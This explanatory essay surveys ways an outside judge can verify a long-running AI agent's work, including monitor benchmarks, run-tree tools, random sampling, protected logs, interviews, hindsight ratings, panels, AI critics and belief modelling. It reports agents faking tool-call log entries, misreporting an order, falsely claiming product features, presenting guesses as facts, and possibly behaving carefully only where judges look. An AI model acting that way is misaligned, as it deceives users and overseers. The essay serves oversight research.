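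In the shop owner's log, her request to compare rents would appear beside the agent's searches and its note that it had "compared rents across the retail park". If none of the searches returned a rent, the retailer could see that without reading through thousands of steps. But the agent's own paragraphs still count as evidence, and the graph can't contain anything that isn't in the log.

### Predicting what a user will object to

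Sun and colleagues tested the graph on AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors, which are models that check an agent's work. One of its three parts, FeedbackTrace, comes close to outside judging. It uses 100 real programming sessions in which the user objected to something the agent had done. The monitor reads only what happened before the objection, then has to describe the one decision the user most needs to confirm and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it. In one session, the agent's clean-up risked deleting data the user wanted to keep.

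Two other models compared each description with a reference answer that people had reviewed. A full match scored 1, a partial match 0.5 and anything else 0. The table also gives the share of sessions in which the monitor cited at least one piece of evidence from the reference answer.

| Monitor | Match, plain log | Match, graph | Evidence found, plain log | Evidence found, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
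| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.46 | 0.49 | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.51 | 0.51 | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.49 | 55% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 48% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.42 | 0.48 | 54% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.26 | 0.28 | 34% | 37% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 55% | 61% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 51% | 57% |

With only 100 sessions, a gain of a few points for any one model could be due to chance. The graph helped all eight monitors find evidence, which makes the gain more believable, although they all read the same sessions. Finding the evidence did not always lead to a better description, as with GPT-5.6 Terra. All the monitors ran with reasoning switched off or set low, so they might do better at higher settings.

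Length made the task harder. Sun and colleagues divided the sessions into thirds by length and averaged the results for three of the monitors. With the plain log, these monitors found evidence in 67% of the shortest sessions and 42% of the longest. The graph raised the rate in the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points, less than half of the 25-point drop.

The test was easier than the retailer's job in one respect, because the monitors knew that every session contained a decision worth raising. In a separate test, three monitors had to say whether a session contained such a decision. Half of the 100 sessions did.

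| Monitor | Real problems flagged, plain log | Real problems flagged, graph | False alarms, plain log | False alarms, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly every real problem only because it flagged nearly everything. GLM-5.3 benefited most from the graph but still missed almost half of the problems.

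The researchers also left out sessions in which the objection depended on something the log didn't contain. For example, if the shop owner had objected to a plan because of her daughter, they would have left out her session. The scores therefore measure how well a model predicts objections that a careful reader could have predicted.

### Exploring a run after it has finished

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for researchers who return to a long run they did not watch. The tool shows the run as a tree, with the research goal at the root and a branch for each direction the agent took, postponed or ruled out. Each ruled-out branch includes a reason. Researchers can go from any paper, experiment or finding to the step that produced it, and back.

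All 12 researchers interviewed before the tool was built had trouble reconstructing what their agents had decided and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited an experiment to 20 samples instead of 2,000.

Fourteen researchers then reviewed two runs each, one with Atlas and one with an ordinary chat log and document viewer. The runs lasted 84 minutes on average and produced about 170 items, such as papers, hypotheses and experiments. The ordinary log contained the same ruled-out options, but people found them hard to spot. The median rating for understanding the agent's decisions was 6.0 with Atlas and 3.8 without it. Median workload, on a scale from 0 to 20, was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 without it.

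These are users' own impressions, and Suh and colleagues say they don't show that verification improved. That caution matters because the improved interface in the Microsoft study made people more confident about errors they had missed. Atlas users had also set the research questions themselves, so they knew what they wanted from the run, whereas the retailer would not.

A smaller trial gives weak evidence that the tree can correct a misleading account. Six of the researchers used Atlas for about a week. One had gathered from the chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to get the dataset it needed.

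For the shop owner's project, such a tree would show the retail park as a closed branch, perhaps with the reason "rent too high". The retailer would then see an option he might otherwise never have considered. But the reasons come from the agent's commentary on the run, so he would still have to look for the rent.

### Excerpts drawn at random

Random selection takes the choice of reading matter away from the agent. If 1% of excerpts contain a certain kind of misconduct, the chance that n independent excerpts contain none is 0.99ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the reader needs 0.99ⁿ to be no more than 0.05:

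n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

He therefore needs 299 excerpts, which would take him about ten hours at two minutes each. If the misconduct appears in only 0.1% of excerpts, he needs 2,995.

The calculation is correct only if the retailer recognises misconduct whenever he reads it, but people in the third Microsoft study missed nearly half of the wrong answers. If he recognises only half of the bad excerpts, the share of all excerpts in which he spots misconduct falls from 1% to 0.5%, and he needs to read 598.

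Sampling works poorly for a single project. If a log of 156 steps contains one decisive error, a reader would have to read 149 steps to have a 95% chance of opening the one with the error. Sampling works better for a developer with thousands of projects who wants to know how often an agent presents guesses as facts. If 299 random excerpts are all clean, and the reader would have recognised a bad one, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

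An excerpt also leaves out the surrounding work, which helps a newcomer follow the shorthand that a person and an agent use with each other. A developer could sample whole days of work instead of single steps, but neighbouring steps tend to be similar, so the developer would learn less about the agent's general habits from 299 steps taken from two or three days than from 299 taken from different projects.

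The parts the judge will read should be drawn after the work is finished, by a method the agent can't predict. Otherwise, the agent could learn to be careful only in those parts.

### Logs the agent cannot edit

Random excerpts from a false log will not help the retailer. A developer can prevent some falsification by having the software that carries out the agent's tool calls write the log and store it where the agent cannot access it. This log would have no entry for a call that never happened, so it would expose faked calls like those METR found after the attack on Hugging Face.

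The log should also include records from the systems the agent acted on. In the Microsoft study, a copy of the online basket from the seller's own system would have shown that the log's entry about the pizza order was false. For the shop owner, the log should include the mail provider's copy of the email the landlord received, instead of the agent's note that it had written to him.

Accurate entries can mislead too. In a case that Sun and colleagues adapted from a real problem, an agent's checks of its connection to an outside service all passed, even though the program had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. Someone who read only the results would have concluded that the connection worked.

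Protected logs take up storage and reduce clients' privacy, since they hold whatever clients typed about their finances. The agent also still chooses its actions, so it could look up the rent only because a search looks good in the log, and then ignore the result.

### Asking the shop owner

By interviewing the shop owner, the retailer could learn about her daughter, the wet Tuesday and the accountant, none of which appears in any log. But the agent spent six weeks talking to her. If she says that small shops have more character, she may always have thought so, or she may be repeating what the agent told her in week three. If her answers affect the grade he gives, the agent again has a reason to influence her. This incentive is weaker than when she gives the grade herself, because the retailer can discount her answers, but he can do so only if he suspects the agent's influence.

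When interviewing the user, a judge can get answers that are easier to check by asking what happened instead of what she thinks of the plan. For example, someone can check whether an accountant changed the forecast, but not whether the user is right to feel pleased. The judge should also grade the plan before learning the user's rating. If the agent drafts the briefing or picks the questions, the interview becomes another way for the agent to choose what the judge learns.

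A statement of her aims from before the project is free of the agent's influence, but it would give the retailer her outdated plan to sell in five years. One from week six is current but may reflect the agent's persuasion. A diary that the agent can't read would help with both problems. An entry from the day of her visit would show that she had turned against the retail park before week four began, but not whether the agent's warnings in week three had prompted the visit.

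There is only indirect evidence on whether such context improves outside verdicts. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that a person's rating history helped their model judges, while Lubrano and colleagues found that psychological profiles did little for theirs. Neither kind of context resembles a fact about the project itself, such as the daughter, so we can't infer from these results how much an interview would help.

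Interviews also take people's time and depend on their willingness to talk. The shop owner may not want to discuss the succession with a stranger before raising it with her daughter. A company with many clients could interview only a few of them, and those who agree may be unusually pleased or angry.

### Waiting for the outcome

Some of what the retailer needs to know will become clear once the shop has opened. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) tested whether an AI learns better from ratings that people give with hindsight. They trained shopping assistants on a simulated customer's preferences. One assistant learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the customer had decided whether to buy and had found out whether the product met their requirement.

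Then 200 people shopped with one of the two assistants. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and could learn about the products only from the assistant. They rated the assistant right after deciding whether to buy. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again.

The researchers also scored each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

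| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Score for the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, but customers of the first assistant did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. One model trained this way told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A judge who rated the assistants at the end of the conversation would have had no reason to prefer the better one.

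Real outcomes take too long to observe for most training, so Liang and colleagues propose simulating them. A model predicts what will happen after the person acts on the advice, and the evaluator sees the prediction before rating. They stress that the prediction must not depend on what the agent said. If the predicting model read the conversation, the agent's false claim about 8K resolution could lead it to predict a happy customer. Leaving the conversation out of its prompt prevents this.

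Liang and colleagues argue that the agent then has no incentive to distort the prediction, even if the simulator makes mistakes. That is true of what the agent says, but the agent still chooses what to recommend. If the simulator always overrates small shops, training will favour recommending them, even if the agent misleads no one.

It is also much easier to establish whether a television has 8K resolution than whether a plan was good. Nobody will find out how the large unit would have done, and a shop's survival may reveal little about its plan. Suppose 70% of shops with good plans survive two years, and 50% of shops with bad plans. If the retailer initially thought there was a 50% chance that a plan was good, learning that the shop had survived should raise that only to 0.7/(0.7 + 0.5), or 58%. A developer would need about 93 shops of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference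 in survival rates.

Hindsight works better for correcting a person's false beliefs about the outcome than for guarding against an agent that changes what she wants. In the experiment, each customer's requirement was fixed, so the agent couldn't change it. If an agent has talked the shop owner into wanting a quiet life, she may look at a small, quiet shop two years later and still give the agent top marks.

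### Adding more judges

A panel reduces errors that differ from one judge to the next. Suppose the error in each judge's grades has a standard deviation of 1 point, and half of the variance comes from a mistake all the judges share. With n judges, the variance of the average error is 0.5 + 0.5/n. Five judges bring the standard deviation down to 0.77 points. A thousand would bring it only to about 0.71, because averaging doesn't remove the shared mistake.

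The panel's record is a likely source of shared mistakes. If it never mentions the daughter, all five retired retailers will miss her, and their agreement will make the verdict look more certain than it is. Similarly, in the study by Chu and colleagues, outsiders who discussed their judgments agreed with each other much more but matched the user hardly any better.

Model judges can also disagree substantially. The match scores for AgentMonBench are averages of two graders, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max. For Claude Sonnet 5 with the plain log, one gave 0.455 and the other 0.300. We can't tell from the average, 0.378, which grader was closer to the truth. The graders agreed more on comparisons. Across all three parts of the benchmark, they agreed in 40 of 48 cases on whether the graph had raised or lowered a monitor's score.

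A panel is more useful when its members know different things. One could read the protected log, another could interview the shop owner and a third could check the rents in the retail park. They would need to share their findings before grading, because otherwise the one who knows that the rent was a guess could be outvoted by the two who don't.

### A second AI as critic

An AI critic could read the whole log and tell the judge which claims to doubt. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, tested a simple version of this. They gave 106 British freelancers 48 two-choice questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the constructed language Lojban. The participants first gave their own estimate, then read an answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time, and spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of suggested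 research questions from the same model.

The suggestions did not help. People who received them were right 73% of the time and those who didn't were right 74% of the time, while accepting every answer would have scored 75%. In both groups, confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose after the research, though less than confidence in its right answers. The research was therefore of some use, but it did not expose most of the mistakes.

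The suggestions made people less confident in the right answers but no more sceptical of the wrong ones. Experts reviewed the suggestions for the 12 questions the model had got wrong and thought only 39% of those suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the truth. Another possible cause, judging by participants' notes, is that several of them took the absence of any contradiction as support for the AI, although they lacked the knowledge to recognise one.

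These results are weak evidence about critics in general, because the advice came from the model being judged, which probably couldn't detect its own mistakes, and because current models are far more capable. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people and an older model, Recchia and colleagues also tried showing arguments for both answers. People who saw these arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

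Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a model beat both unaided people and the model alone. On factual questions, people who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The pattern doesn't prove this, because harder questions may also have led to longer conversations. But if they are right, people's success did not depend on catching the model's errors, which the retailer needs to do.

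The participants had written down their own estimates before they saw the AI's answer, so that precaution was not enough. It might work better for the retailer, who knows the subject, than for a freelancer guessing about surgery.

If a developer rewards the critic for convincing the retailer, the critic also has an incentive to influence her, and may learn to make weak objections sound serious. It would be safer to base the reward on whether the protected log supports each objection. That works for a claim like "the agent never looked up the rent", but not for the claim that the agent pressed her too hard.

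### Correcting for what the judge believed

A developer could work out what the retailer wrongly believed and reinterpret his grade, instead of giving him more information. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some evaluators saw the hand in front of the ball on video, thought it was holding the ball and gave it a good rating. A developer who knows this can treat the rating as evidence that grasping is good, and training no longer has to reward the hand for being in front of the ball.

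The earlier model by Lang and colleagues required a probability for every run that could have produced the record. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic. They assume instead that the judge thinks in features, such as whether the forecast is sound. Each feature ω has a value R(ω) to him. A run ξ contains each feature to some degree λ(ξ, ω), while a judge who sees the record o believes that the degree is ε(o, ω). The run's true value and the judge's score are then:

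G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) · R(ω)

G_O(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) · R(ω)

Suppose the retailer cares about two features, a sound forecast and a finished plan. He gives 8 points to a finished plan whose forecast he believes is sound, but the forecast relies on a guessed rent. He gives 5 to an unfinished plan with a sound forecast. A developer who knows what he believed in each case can work out that a sound forecast is worth 5 and finishing the plan is worth 3. The plan with the guessed rent is finished but lacks a sound forecast, so its true value to him is 3.

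This fails if the judge assumes that every finished plan has a sound forecast and never grades an unfinished one. The developer can then learn from the scores only that the two features together are worth 8, not whether finishing the plan is worth 1 or 7. This is the ambiguity from the earlier model, which Lang and Forré write as Λ(ker E ∩ V). V is the set of feature values the developer considers possible, and ker E contains the changes to those values that would leave all the judge's scores unchanged. Λ converts these changes into changes in the true values of runs.

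The ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible run are a weighted sum of the features the judge believed he saw in various records. In the example, subtracting the unfinished plan's features from those he saw in the finished one gives the features of a finished plan without a sound forecast. The developer can therefore choose practice cases that separate the features, such as a deliberately unfinished plan.

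The developer still has to find out what the retailer believed. Lang and colleagues note that a person's values and way of choosing can't both be learned from the same choices without further assumptions. The simplest solution would be for the retailer to write down what he thinks happened before he gives a grade.

Lang and Forré propose using large AI models to supply the features and the judge's likely beliefs. They prove that an imperfect model of the judge can be good enough if its features can be translated into the judge's features in a way that fits his beliefs. The proposal is theoretical, and they report no experiments. It also requires someone or something to know what the agent did, and if an AI supplies that knowledge, the developer has to trust its account of the run. Even a perfect correction would reveal what the retailer would have thought of the small unit if he had understood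 the file, which may still differ from what the unit is worth to the shop owner.

### Matching the remedies to the shop owner's project

The retailer can't use every remedy on a single business plan, and he doesn't need to, because each gap has a source that is likely to fill it.

| What he doesn't know | Where he could look | What could still mislead him |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent looked up the rent | The protected search log, next to the agent's claim | The agent may have found the rent and ignored it |
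| Why the retail park dropped out of the plan | A tree of the options, checked against the log | The recorded reason is the agent's own |
| Her daughter and her visit to the retail park | An interview, or a diary the agent could not read | She may not know what changed her mind |
| Who corrected the forecast | The agent's last version compared with the finished plan | She may have told the agent what to change by phone |
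| Whether the agent often pressures clients | Random excerpts from many projects | He may not recognise pressure when he reads it |
| Whether the small unit was a good choice | Accounts from the first two years | Luck, and no large unit to compare it with |

If he has two hours, he could start by writing down what he thinks happened and giving a provisional grade, so the developer can see what he believed before anyone corrected him. He could then spend half an hour asking the shop owner for facts, and the rest comparing her account with the agent's files and the protected log, reading most closely where they differ. If the agent's last forecast contains an error that is missing from the finished plan, someone else corrected it, and he can ask the owner who did.

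A company that trains an agent on thousands of projects can't spend two hours reviewing each one. It could do so for a few chosen at random and measure how often the fuller review changes the grade, and in which direction. If the grade usually falls because the agent presented guesses as facts, the company should check the other projects for that before using their grades in training.
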